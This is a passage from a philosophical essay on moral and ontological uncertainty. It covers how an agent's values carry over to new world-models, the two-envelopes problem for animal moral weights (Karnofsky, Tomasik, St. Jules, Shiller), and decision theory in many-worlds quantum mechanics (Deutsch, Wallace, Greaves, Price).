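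Kosoy has another answer to Wentworth, similar to what she told Demski about everyday ontologies. The agent starts with a loose model that contains the things it values, and considers only hypotheses that refine this model. Each hypothesis comes with a map that translates it back to the original model, so a single reward function covers them all and the agent needs no normalization. The drawback is that the agent can't believe a theory in which the things it values have no counterpart. If its starting model includes ghosts, "ghost" must mean something in every theory it considers, though the loose model may allow a universe that has no ghosts at present.

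Demski and Wentworth disagree about whether a general method could match the variables of one model to those of another. Wentworth thinks one probably exists, as long as it can report an error instead of a wrong match when a variable, such as ghosts, has no counterpart. Demski thinks we shouldn't impose a method from outside, because the agent has its own preferences about how to respond when something it values turns out not to exist. People have long experience of losing belief in things they valued, and he would have an AI learn which ways of coping with the loss they endorse on reflection. Wentworth agrees that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors, which narrows the disagreement. Someone who has left food out for the ghosts every evening would learn from Wentworth's method that the word matches nothing, and would still have to decide whether to keep doing so.

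## The dispute over how much animal welfare counts

A donor who wants to reduce suffering knows that chickens exist but may not know whether they suffer, or how much their suffering matters compared with a person's. Writers on philanthropy disagree about whether this doubt concerns the facts or the donor's own values. Large sums of money depend on the answer, and the people arguing about it have assigned numbers to their doubts.

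The foundation Open Philanthropy had to decide how to divide its money between helping people and helping farm animals. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) describes two views that lead to different decisions. People with a human-centric view give other animals no moral weight. People with an animal-inclusive view think that most of the fish, birds and mammals a donor could help have at least 1% as much weight as a human.

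Suppose there is an even chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and an even chance that it counts for nothing. Its expected weight is then

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5\%$$

of a human's. Helping 300,000 chickens is worth as much as helping 1,500 humans, so it beats a grant that helps 1,000 humans. Helping 100,000 chickens is worth only as much as helping 500 humans, so it doesn't.

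In practice, spending on animals would nearly always come out ahead. Karnofsky supposes that a dollar spent on freeing hens from cages improves 1,000 chicken-years of life, while the best charities for people need \$500 to improve one human year by the same amount. If a chicken-year counts for 0.5% as much as a human year, the dollar spent on hens is worth five human years, which makes it 2,500 times as effective.

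If the chicken is the unit instead, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. Even a 10% chance that the human-centric view is right then makes a human's expected value enormous, so the donor should help the people. Karnofsky finds it more intuitive to use the human as the unit, but he sees no clear principle for choosing. He also asks whether a funder should treat such views as empirical beliefs, to which it can assign probabilities, or as separate agents with different goals.

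### Why the unit changes the answer

The reversal doesn't depend on the possibility that chickens count for nothing. Suppose instead that a chicken counts either 1% or 0.01% as much as a human, with equal probability.

| | If a chicken counts 1% | If a chicken counts 0.01% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chicken, measured in humans | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00505 |
| One human, measured in chickens | 100 | 10,000 | 5,050 |

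Measured in humans, the 300,000 chickens have an expected value of 1,515, so the donor should help them rather than the 1,000 humans. Measured in chickens, the 1,000 humans have an expected value of about 5 million, so the donor should help the humans. If the two measurements were consistent, the expected value of one chicken in humans times the expected value of one human in chickens would be 1, but it is about 25. This happens because the expected value of an uncertain positive ratio times the expected value of its inverse is always more than 1.

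This is the *two-envelopes paradox* in another form. Somebody puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, and you pick one at random. The other envelope contains either twice as much as yours or half as much, with equal probability, so it seems to be worth $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ times as much as yours, and you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back.

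If the envelopes hold \$10 and \$20, you gain \$10 by switching from the smaller and lose \$10 by switching from the larger. The figure of 1.25 is mistaken because it uses "the amount in my envelope" as its unit, and that unit is worth \$10 when you would gain and \$20 when you would lose.

Variable units aren't always a mistake. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, proves a sufficient condition for using one safely. Let $A$ and $B$ be the values of two options and $Z$ the unit. Divide the possibilities into cases $E_1, \dots, E_n$ so that the ratios $A/Z$ and $B/Z$ are each constant within a case. If $Z$ also has the same nonzero expected value $z$ in every case, and $a_i$ is the value of $A/Z$ in case $E_i$, then

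$$E[A] = \sum_i P(E_i)\,z\,a_i = z\,E[A/Z]$$

The same holds for $B$, so if $z$ is positive, ranking by expected ratio gives the same order as ranking by expected value. The total in the two envelopes is a safe unit because it is \$30 whichever one you picked.

For the donor, the condition makes the human a safe unit if helping a human is worth the same however much chickens count. If helping a chicken is worth the same in both cases instead, the chicken is the safe unit, and helping a human is worth 100 times as much in one case as in the other. Ackermans's theorem applies to options whose values are already on a single scale, so it can't be used to determine which value stays constant. The donor needs some other reason to think that one of them does.

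### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, thinks that sometimes there is no such reason. In his example, two elephants and a human are about to feel pain, and you can spare either the human or both elephants. Suppose that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, an old estimate that Tomasik knows is wrong but keeps for the arithmetic. Suppose also that you think it equally likely that every animal counts the same and that animals count in proportion to their neurons. If the human counts as 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or 0.5, which averages to 1.25. If the two elephants together count as 1, the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, which also averages to 1.25.

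Tomasik thinks one version of the problem has a solution. Suppose you have a single utility function that measures pleasure by the activity of certain neurons. Scientists have measured the human's pleasure as 1, but they have studied elephants less closely, and the two elephants' combined pleasure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. If you choose the elephants instead of the human, you lose 0.5 or gain 1, so you gain 0.25 on average. The argument for switching back to the human fails because it uses the elephants' pleasure, which is unknown, as the unit.

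The other version has two utility functions. On $f_1$ the two elephants matter half as much as the human, and on $f_2$ they matter twice as much. If the human is worth 1 on both functions, the elephants are worth 1.25 on average. But multiplying $f_1$ by 1,000 changes none of the preferences it represents, and then the human is worth 500.5 on average and the elephants only 251. Tomasik concludes that nobody should average weights that differ for moral reasons, or at least that doing so requires an arbitrary assumption about scale. He prefers to imagine a "moral parliament" where factions that favor different weights bargain over how to spend his resources.

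Karnofsky's plan for the foundation is similar. He proposes dividing the money into "buckets", each spent according to a different worldview. Suppose somebody finds a way to improve 2 million years of human life for \$1 million. That is two years per dollar, against the equivalent of five for the hens, so a donor who averaged the weights would decline. Karnofsky thinks a funder that takes both worldviews seriously should accept such an unusually good opportunity to help people.

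Tomasik is right that rescaling one of two unrelated utility functions can reverse the choice, as it did for the diamond maker's two machines. But a donor who is unsure how much chickens' welfare counts may not have two utility functions. The donor could treat brain size as evidence of how much an animal feels or as part of what makes the animal matter, and the same credences about elephants and neurons fit either view.

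### Our own experience as the fixed point

Michael St. Jules was also sceptical of averaging such weights until late 2023. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that most of the doubt about animals is factual and that the human case should be the fixed point of comparison (St. Jules, 2024).

St. Jules starts from how people value their own experience. Someone with a toothache cares about how it feels, and wouldn't care less after learning that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, or that pain works through a different chemical. Rival theories of consciousness are attempts to explain this same experience. So a person can hold the badness of the toothache constant across the theories and ask how likely it is under each that something similar happens in a chicken. St. Jules compares finding out that chickens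 suffer to finding out that ice is water, because a person would learn that the world contains more of what they already value.

He thinks the chicken can't be the fixed point because we understand its suffering only by comparison with our own. The chicken may also have no experiences at all, in which case calculating a human's value in chickens would require dividing by zero.

Externalism about reference supports only one of the argument's two parts. If "suffering" refers to whatever our own samples of it really are, then theories of consciousness are rival accounts of one thing, and whether chickens have it is a question of fact. But this doesn't imply that a human's suffering is worth the same on every theory. St. Jules supports that claim by appealing to our direct acquaintance with how bad suffering feels, which doesn't change when we revise our views about neurons. Together, the two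 parts give a donor a reason to think that the human satisfies Ackermans's condition and the chicken doesn't.

One commenter on St. Jules's post tried to find a rival fixed point. Two theories may agree on how many neurons a brain needs to have any experience but disagree on whether welfare grows in proportion to the number of neurons or to its square. Suppose the simplest conscious creature has one unit of neurons, a chicken has 10 and a human has 1,000. We can hold either the human's welfare or the simplest creature's welfare constant across the two theories.

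| What stays constant | Chicken, proportional theory | Chicken, square theory | Human, proportional theory | Human, square theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplest creature = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the theories are equally likely, the donor in the first row should help 300,000 chickens, as before. In the second row, a chicken is worth 55 on average and a human 500,500, so the donor should help the 1,000 humans.

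The commenter thinks we may sometimes have reason to believe that humans have more welfare on one theory than on another. But a person who became convinced of the square theory would not find their toothache had become a thousand times worse. They know what the toothache is like, but not what it is like to be the simplest conscious creature. If the donor's doubt is only about what happens in other animals, this seems a good enough reason to prefer the first row, and it is the principle Karnofsky lacked.

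But Karnofsky bases the human-centric view on distrust of explicit estimates of moral weight, and on the idea that we have special obligations to other humans, rather than on that kind of doubt. He sees little place for a version based on confidence that animals aren't conscious, because he thinks no evidence could currently justify that confidence. Someone who is torn over special obligations could learn everything about how chickens feel and still not know how much they count. The even chance that a chicken counts for nothing would then describe the donor's uncertainty about morality. It also wouldn't be obvious that helping a human has the same value in both cases, since the reason to help a fellow human may be stronger if special obligations exist.

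### Which similarities matter

St. Jules supports his view with a story from Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on which beings matter morally. Muehlhauser sprained his ankle playing soccer and didn't notice for five seconds, until the pain flooded in. His reaction was "whatever this is, I sure hope nothing like it happens to fish". St. Jules takes "whatever this is" to show that people care about the experience itself, whatever it turns out to be.

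Muehlhauser then thought about the five seconds before he noticed the pain, when his body was already responding to the injury. If that is all that happens when a fish gets hurt, he isn't sure he cares. His ankle injury gave him two samples: the felt pain, which clearly matters to him, and the unnoticed injury, whose importance he doubts. A fish may have states that resemble each in some ways, and the samples don't determine which resemblances matter. This is the qua problem again. Muehlhauser might need to learn more about fish to answer, or he might know everything about the fish and still have to decide which resemblances matter to him.

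The same thing happens with amounts. St. Jules mentions several ways to measure how intense a pain is, including the number of neurons involved, the share of all the animal's neurons they make up, and how much of the animal's attention the pain takes. A chicken whose whole attention is on its broken leg is at the top of the scale by the last measure but far below a human by the first. These measures can rank two animals in opposite orders, just as temperature and quantity of heat can rank two bodies. One of the pain measures may be the right one for how bad the pain feels to the chicken. If there is no fact about that, the choice between them is up to the donor.

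St. Jules himself makes a similar point about how to count minds. If a whole brain is conscious, the same brain without one of its neurons is probably conscious too, and so are very many other overlapping parts. If each counted separately, their number could grow so fast with brain size that a single whale might matter more than all living humans. He is fairly confident that both the whole brain and the brain minus one neuron are conscious, but he doesn't think he should count them twice. He calls this moral uncertainty, which seems right because even an agreed list of conscious systems wouldn't settle how to add them up.

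### More than one human measure

St. Jules concedes that the human case doesn't provide a single unit. People have both unpleasant feelings and considered preferences about how their lives should go. Suppose a certain feeling matters either twice as much as a certain preference or half as much, with equal probability. If we hold the feeling's value constant, the preference is worth 1.25 times as much on average. If we hold the preference's value constant, the feeling is worth 1.25 times as much on average. Both are human and familiar, so he thinks it plausible that neither should be the one held constant.

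One of Tomasik's examples shows how much this can matter even when no animals are involved. Jim has a happy childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after several months of pain. A traditional utilitarian thinks his life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and gives them values of 10 and −1. A negative utilitarian, who puts more weight on suffering, thinks it contained ten times as much suffering as happiness. We are equally unsure between them. If both agree that the happiness was worth 10, the suffering is −100 on the negative view, and Jim's life has an average value of

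$$0.5 \times (10 - 1) + 0.5 \times (10 - 100) = -40.5$$

If both agree instead that the suffering was worth −1, the happiness is only 0.1 on the negative view, and the average is

$$0.5 \times (10 - 1) + 0.5 \times (0.1 - 1) = 4.05$$

Jim might know exactly how his childhood and his illness felt, and this knowledge wouldn't tell him which to hold constant.

St. Jules suggests using each human reference point in turn as the unit. Sometimes they all give the same answer. Let $R$ be a reference point, and let $C_R$ and $H_R$ be the values of helping a chicken and a human, measured in units of $R$. Suppose that, for any strength a moral reason might have in the human's case, the chicken has at least half the human's probability of giving us a reason 1/100 as strong. Then, for every $R$ to which this applies,

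$$E[C_R] \geq 0.5 \times 0.01 \times E[H_R] = 0.005\,E[H_R]$$

and 300,000 chickens outweigh 1,000 humans whichever human unit the donor uses.

This is the best part of his case, because it doesn't require a choice between the units. But the assumption has to hold for every kind of reason the donor takes seriously. Kant held that we have duties only to rational beings. The philosophers Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard have defended duties to animals on broadly Kantian grounds. St. Jules admits that this disagreement may be purely moral. He leaves open whether Regan and Korsgaard apply Kant's reasons to more creatures or replace them with different reasons, which might be much weaker.

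When the reference points conflict, he recommends methods that don't compare theories, such as a moral parliament or variance normalization. But Gustafsson argues that variance normalization and several similar rules can recommend a sequence of choices that has a lower expected moral value than the opposite choices according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

St. Jules is also much less convinced that his approach works for deeper disagreements, such as that between realists and illusionists about consciousness. Realists think that experiences have private, indescribable qualities, while illusionists think that experiences only seem to have them. We could try to hold constant whatever makes us judge that our pains have such qualities, since both sides agree that we make the judgement. But a realist may think that the qualities themselves make pain bad, and that our judgements are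 only a sign of them. St. Jules compares this complaint to Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as the target. The philosopher François Kammerer argues that if private qualities would make pain bad, it would be an amazing coincidence for pain to be exactly as bad without them.

St. Jules thinks the best response is to value consciousness, "whatever it is". Someone who already values consciousness this way faces only the factual question of what it is, but someone who valued the private qualities themselves would have to give up that goal and adopt a new one.

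### The Moral Weights Project

The Moral Weights Project, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how much various farmed animals count compared with humans. Its estimates average over many theories, so Tomasik's objection could undermine them. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, replies that the project averages only over factual theories about how strongly different animals feel pleasure and pain, not over moral theories. It assumes *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain matter.

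Each factual theory treats something observable, such as brain size or how an animal avoids harm, as evidence of how strongly the animal feels. The project fixes the scale by giving a human a weight of 1 under every theory and a thing with no welfare a weight of 0. Shiller defends the constant human value much as St. Jules does, by arguing that a pricked finger feels just as bad however many neurons turn out to be responsible. He would therefore accept the calculation on which the two elephants are worth 1.25 humans and reject the reverse one, provided that brain size is only evidence of how much elephants feel.

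The project avoids Tomasik's problem by assuming hedonism, which settles the evaluative question in advance. Shiller acknowledges that most philosophers reject hedonism, but defends it as a convenient assumption that is close enough to the truth to be informative. He also considers the possibility that there is no fact about how strongly a chicken or a shrimp feels, in which case the question would be how we want to classify its states. He thinks this would be a problem for the project's aims but not for its method. He seems right about the method, but a donor who used the estimates would then be treating somebody's classification as a measurement.

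Shiller thinks that some moral theories can share a scale too. Hedonism could share one with a theory that also values personal autonomy but agrees with hedonism about pleasure and pain, and for the same reasons. The person unsure about beauty could likewise hold the value of welfare constant. The two utilitarians who disagreed about Jim's life can't share a scale this way, because they disagree about pleasure and pain.

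### An alien with its own unit

Readers of both posts objected that the human unit looks arbitrary if someone else could use a different one. Suppose a human and an intelligent alien have the same evidence about each other's brains, and both want to reduce suffering impartially. Each holds its own kind's suffering constant and concludes that the other kind counts for more in expectation. St. Jules accepts this result. Neither can feel what the other feels, so their evidence still differs, and they may not even value exactly the same thing.

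A commenter on Shiller's post describes a case in which the disagreement makes a single person predictably lose money. Someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain must choose between benefiting a human and benefiting an alien, whose welfare may count twice as much as the human's, the same or half as much. With no experience to go on, they are indifferent, and would accept a penny to benefit the human. But they know that they will soon have human experiences, adopt the human unit and find the alien worth more in expectation. They will then pay two pennies to benefit the alien instead.

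Shiller answers that the story depends on an unstated assumption about probabilities. Suppose human suffering and alien suffering could each have a strength of 10 or 20, and one is twice the other. Someone who learns that human suffering has a strength of 20 then knows that alien suffering has a strength of 10, and shouldn't switch. Alien suffering can be equally likely to count for twice or half as much as human suffering after every possible discovery only if the person's starting probabilities were lopsided or spread without limit.

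The commenter replies that nobody reasons this way. To do so, a person would have to ask how bad they had expected pain to be before they had ever felt any, and then treat their actual pain as surprisingly bad or surprisingly mild. The commenter suspects that the question makes no sense.

If that is right, human pain serves as a unit of measurement, like the metal bar that was once a metre long by definition, and we didn't discover its size. A person has good reason to use this unit, because human pain is what they care about and the only suffering they know directly. The alien has equally good reason to use its own pain as the unit, so neither can claim that the other is wrong about the facts. This makes little difference to the donor's choice between people and chickens because, as St. Jules points out, chickens presumably have no impartial view about how much humans count.

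## Branching quantum worlds as a test case

A donor's doubts about chickens may be partly moral, and doubt about quantum mechanics may also involve one's goals. Doubt about quantum mechanics looks purely scientific because the rival theories describe the physical world and agree about nearly every experiment. But one of them replaces a chance event with several events that all happen, and a goal formed without that theory in mind may not cover them.

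Suppose a physicist measures a particle's spin, which can come out "up" or "down". Before the measurement, quantum mechanics describes the particle as a combination of both results, each with a number called its amplitude. The square of the amplitude's size is the result's *weight*, and the weights add up to one. In a one-outcome theory, the measurement produces a single result by chance, and under the *Born rule*, the chance of each result equals its weight.

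On the many-worlds theory, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, nothing selects a result. The combination spreads to the instrument and then to the physicist, so one branch contains a physicist who sees "up" and another contains a physicist who sees "down". Each branch has a weight, and the two no longer noticeably affect each other. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, describes branching as a large-scale pattern in the ordinary physics, without sharp boundaries. The "up" branch is a bundle of branches with a definite weight but no definite number of members.

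Alice has always believed that a quantum measurement has a single outcome, and her goal is to get as much utility as she can. She can have 4 units for certain or take a bet that pays 10 if the spin is up, which has weight 0.5, and nothing otherwise. On the one-outcome theory, the bet is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, so she should take it. Then she begins to suspect that many worlds is true. If it is, the bet will certainly give one future Alice 10 and another nothing, and it is unclear what her old goal implies about that.

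### Treating weights as chances

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that the bet is still worth 5. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, argues for this from rules about rational preference that don't mention probability. Call the bet's value $v$. If two people take opposite sides of a bet, he assumes, the values of the two sides add up to zero. The other side of Alice's bet, which loses 10 on "up" and nothing on "down", is therefore worth $-v$. He also assumes that adding a guaranteed payment of 10 raises the value of any bet by 10, so the other side plus this payment is worth $10 - v$. Whoever holds that combination gets nothing on "up" and 10 on "down". This is Alice's bet with the results swapped, and since the two weights are equal, Deutsch treats it as the same bet. So

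$$v = 10 - v, \qquad v = 5$$

Deutsch then extends the result to unequal weights. He concludes that a rational agent who accepts quantum mechanics without the Born rule will still act as if the rule were true.

Critics have looked for hidden assumptions in Deutsch's proof. His notation records the payoffs and the quantum state but not how the measurement is done, so he assumes that a rational agent doesn't care how it is done. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) argues that he also relies on an unstated assumption that is already probabilistic.

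In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), the philosopher David Wallace rebuilt the argument to remove such gaps. He compares a bet that pays on "up" with one that pays on "down". After either bet, the winner can throw away the record of the result and keep the money. If the weights are equal, the two bets then leave the world in the same physical state, and Wallace assumes that an agent has no reason to prefer one way of reaching a state over another.

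For unequal weights, suppose the winning branch has weight 2/3 and the losing branch 1/3. The winner can make a further measurement that splits her branch into two, each with weight 1/3, without affecting her money. There are now three branches of equal weight, two of which contain the money. If, as Wallace assumes, agents don't care about branching as such, the original bet must be worth as much as one that pays on two of three equally weighted results.

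The most natural alternative is to count the branches and give each equal weight. Under this rule Alice's bet is worth 5, but if the winner makes another, pointless measurement after the payout, two of the three branches contain winners and the bet is worth about 6.7. Wallace and Greaves both reject the rule, mainly because there is no exact number of branches to count.

Wallace's theorem is that an agent who satisfies his axioms must maximize expected utility with quantum weights in place of probabilities. This agent makes the same bets as someone who believes in single outcomes and sets their credences by the Born rule. In his earlier *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace says the best reading of such proofs is that objective probability *is* quantum weight.

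If he is right, Alice's uncertainty is factual. She always cared about her chances, and the two theories disagree about what a chance is, much as rival theories of heat disagreed about what warmth is. She should take the bet whatever her credence in many worlds, because it is worth 5 on both theories.

### The weights as degrees of caring

Greaves thinks Alice can't treat the weights as chances in the usual sense, because there is nothing for her to be uncertain about. Alice knows that she will see "up" in one branch and "down" in another. If she asks which she will *really* see, she wrongly assumes that she has only one future.

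In Greaves's view, decision theory can still apply if the weights measure how much Alice cares about each branch. Greaves imagines someone who hates olives deciding whether to sign a form. If they sign, their spin-up successor will be force-fed olives and their spin-down successor will get chocolate. If they don't, neither successor gets anything. The choice depends on how much they care about each successor, not on any fact about which one is "really me." On this reading, the 0.5 in Alice's calculation is the share of her concern that goes to the winner, and her bet is still worth 5.

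An agent unsure which theory is true then uses both kinds of number in the same sum, because its credence in many worlds is a degree of belief and the branch weights within many worlds are degrees of caring.

Greaves doesn't think Deutsch and Wallace have proved that Alice must distribute her concern this way. Without uncertainty, it isn't obvious that a rational agent should be indifferent to how someone carries out a measurement. Greaves accepts the rule as something close to a basic principle and defends it partly by elimination, since sensible alternatives are very hard to find. She compares it to caring about one's own future. Someone who thinks a person is only a series of causally connected stages can't prove that the present stage should care about the later ones, but that care still seems reasonable.

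Someone who accepts this principle can keep an old goal unchanged when moving to many worlds. But Alice's original goal was about chances, and she now needs a principle about how much to care about several real people.

### Something new to have preferences about

The philosopher Huw Price denies that rationality supplies such a principle. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he argues that many worlds adds something to reality that the agent can care about, the whole spread of outcomes across branches. His slogan is "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference". The instruction to maximize the weighted average is already a preference about the whole spread, and rationality doesn't prescribe preferences. Alice's old goal doesn't settle the matter, because she formed it when she thought only one of the outcomes would exist.

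Price illustrates this by imagining that he loses a leg to a shark. A clinic offers to copy his other leg and attach the copy, and he would accept the small risk that the operation goes wrong. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. He is much less happy with this, and it doesn't help to learn that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

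He explains the difference by looking at why we ignore an unlikely misfortune. If only one outcome occurs, we discount the unlucky version of ourselves because we are confident that version won't exist. That reason doesn't apply in many worlds, where the unlucky version certainly exists, whatever its weight.

Price thinks choosing between spreads of outcomes across branches is like choosing how to divide goods within a group. A parent can leave \$1,000 to each of seven children, or \$1,100 to six of them and \$1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would call it unjust. Preferences about how outcomes are spread across branches needn't favor equality, however. Price suggests that a believer in many worlds might like lotteries, since a trivial sacrifice by most of her successors makes it certain that one of them wins the jackpot.

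### Can the old rules absorb the new preference?

Greaves answered one version of this objection before Price published it. She compares an arbitrary ranking of whole branching worlds to an arbitrary ranking of lotteries in a one-outcome world. Ordinary decision theory already forbids most rankings of lotteries, and nobody objects to this. Price replies that the cases differ because a lottery in a one-outcome world is not a collection of real people.

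Greaves has also suggested that the successors differ from the seven children because all of them are the agent. Price answers that decision theory has never depended on whose welfare is at stake, since people can bet for a child's sake or make plans on their deathbeds.

Wallace replies that Price violates the axiom of continuity if he refuses to accept any weight of some terrible outcome, however tiny, for a modest gain. Such a rule also seems impossible to follow if every action leaves some low-weight branch in which things go terribly wrong. If Price's concern is less absolute, Wallace thinks Price can build it into his utility function by making bad outcomes count for more and good ones for less. Wallace's theory allows an agent to do this on coming to believe in many worlds, though Wallace says he doesn't feel inclined to.

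Anyone who gives this second reply concedes a lot, because an agent who revises her utilities after accepting a new physics has changed what she wants, even if the weights work exactly like chances.

Alice also cannot always build her concern into the utility of each payoff. Suppose she dislikes inequality between branches, and values a set of payoffs at their weighted average minus half their average distance from it. Both payoffs of her bet are 5 away from the average of 5, so the bet is worth $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$, and she prefers the certain 4.

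Now suppose a measurement with two equally weighted branches gives one successor 10 and offers the other the original choice between a certain 4 and the bet.

| Second successor's choice | Payoffs by weight | Average | Average distance | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 4 | 10 (0.5), 4 (0.5) | 7 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Bet | 10 (0.75), 0 (0.25) | 7.5 | 3.75 | 5.625 |

Alice wants this successor to bet. But if the successor considers only her own future, she will prefer the 4, just as Alice would have. Wallace's axiom of *diachronic consistency* rules out such conflicts between an agent and her later selves. He argues that branching happens all the time, so an agent constantly at odds with her successors couldn't carry out any plan.

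Alice can avoid the conflict if her successor keeps caring about every branch, including the one that already has 10, because the successor will then bet as well. But the successor's choice will depend on a branch she can no longer affect, which violates Wallace's assumption that an agent's preferences depend only on the state of her own branch.

Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, questions the practice of ignoring such branches. We can ignore possibilities that didn't happen, but the other branches remain physically real after we split from them. Caring about them doesn't seem irrational, much as a parent dividing money among children may take into account what one of them already has.

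The dispute continues. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) object that all such proofs begin with a definition of a rational agent, and that anyone can ask why they should be rational in that sense. Wallace can reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem. Someone who is 99% sure that an apparently fair coin will land heads violates none of its axioms, so the rule that credences should match known chances is an extra postulate there too.

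*The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) derives the weights from the requirement that they stay stable when we divide branches more finely, without assuming anything about rational choice. It presents this as a result about which weights the physics allows, not about how agents should divide their credence. Such a result doesn't answer Price, who can accept that the weights are physically special and still ask why anyone should care less about a person in a low-weight branch.

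### Two units that used to be one

If Price is right, Alice's uncertainty is only partly factual. Whether many worlds is true is a question about physics. But even if she knew it was true and knew every branch and its weight, she would still have to decide how much she minds inequality between branches. Her old goal doesn't determine that, so she would be forming a new preference.

She also has to compare the two theories. The bet is better than the certain 4 by 1 unit if there is a single outcome, and worse by 1.5 units if many worlds is true. Her many-worlds values have their own unit, so let $k$ be the factor that converts them to the old one. If she gives the one-outcome theory a credence of 0.8, the bet's expected advantage is

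$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1.5k = 0.8 - 0.3k$$

She should take the bet if $k$ is below about 2.7 and the certain 4 if it is above.

She could look for a fixed point, and guaranteed payments seem a good choice because they create no inequality among future Alices. If every future Alice getting 10 instead of nothing is worth the same on both theories, then $k$ is 1 and she should take the bet.

But she might instead hold constant the value of there being a real future Alice who gets 10 instead of nothing. On the one-outcome theory, this is worth 10. In many worlds, the bet produces such an Alice and leaves nobody with less than nothing, and she values the bet at 2.5. On this basis $k$ is 10/2.5 = 4, and she should take the certain 4.

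Her old goal doesn't determine which of these to hold constant, because when she believed she had only one future, "every future Alice gets 10" and "a real future Alice gets 10" described the same outcome. Many people would probably choose the first, because only guaranteed payments are unaffected by her new dislike of inequality. That is a reason to adopt it, but it comes from her new preference, not her old goal.

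Wallace's theorem doesn't supply the unit either, because it applies to an agent who already accepts many worlds and leaves the zero and unit of her utility function open. But if branch weights simply are chances, a guaranteed 10 is the same prize on both theories, and Alice has the same reason to value it equally on both as she would have to value a litre of water equally under rival theories of its chemistry.

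Alice's credence of 0.8 may depend on the same dispute. Every sequence of results happens in some branch, so no sequence rules out many worlds. Greaves suggests that a believer can still treat results as evidence if her degrees of caring set her betting odds. In his earlier *Probability in the Everett World*, Price objects that this makes the evidence depend on the decision theory. Someone who isn't convinced that the weights should guide her bets would then also be unable to learn from experiments whether many worlds is true.
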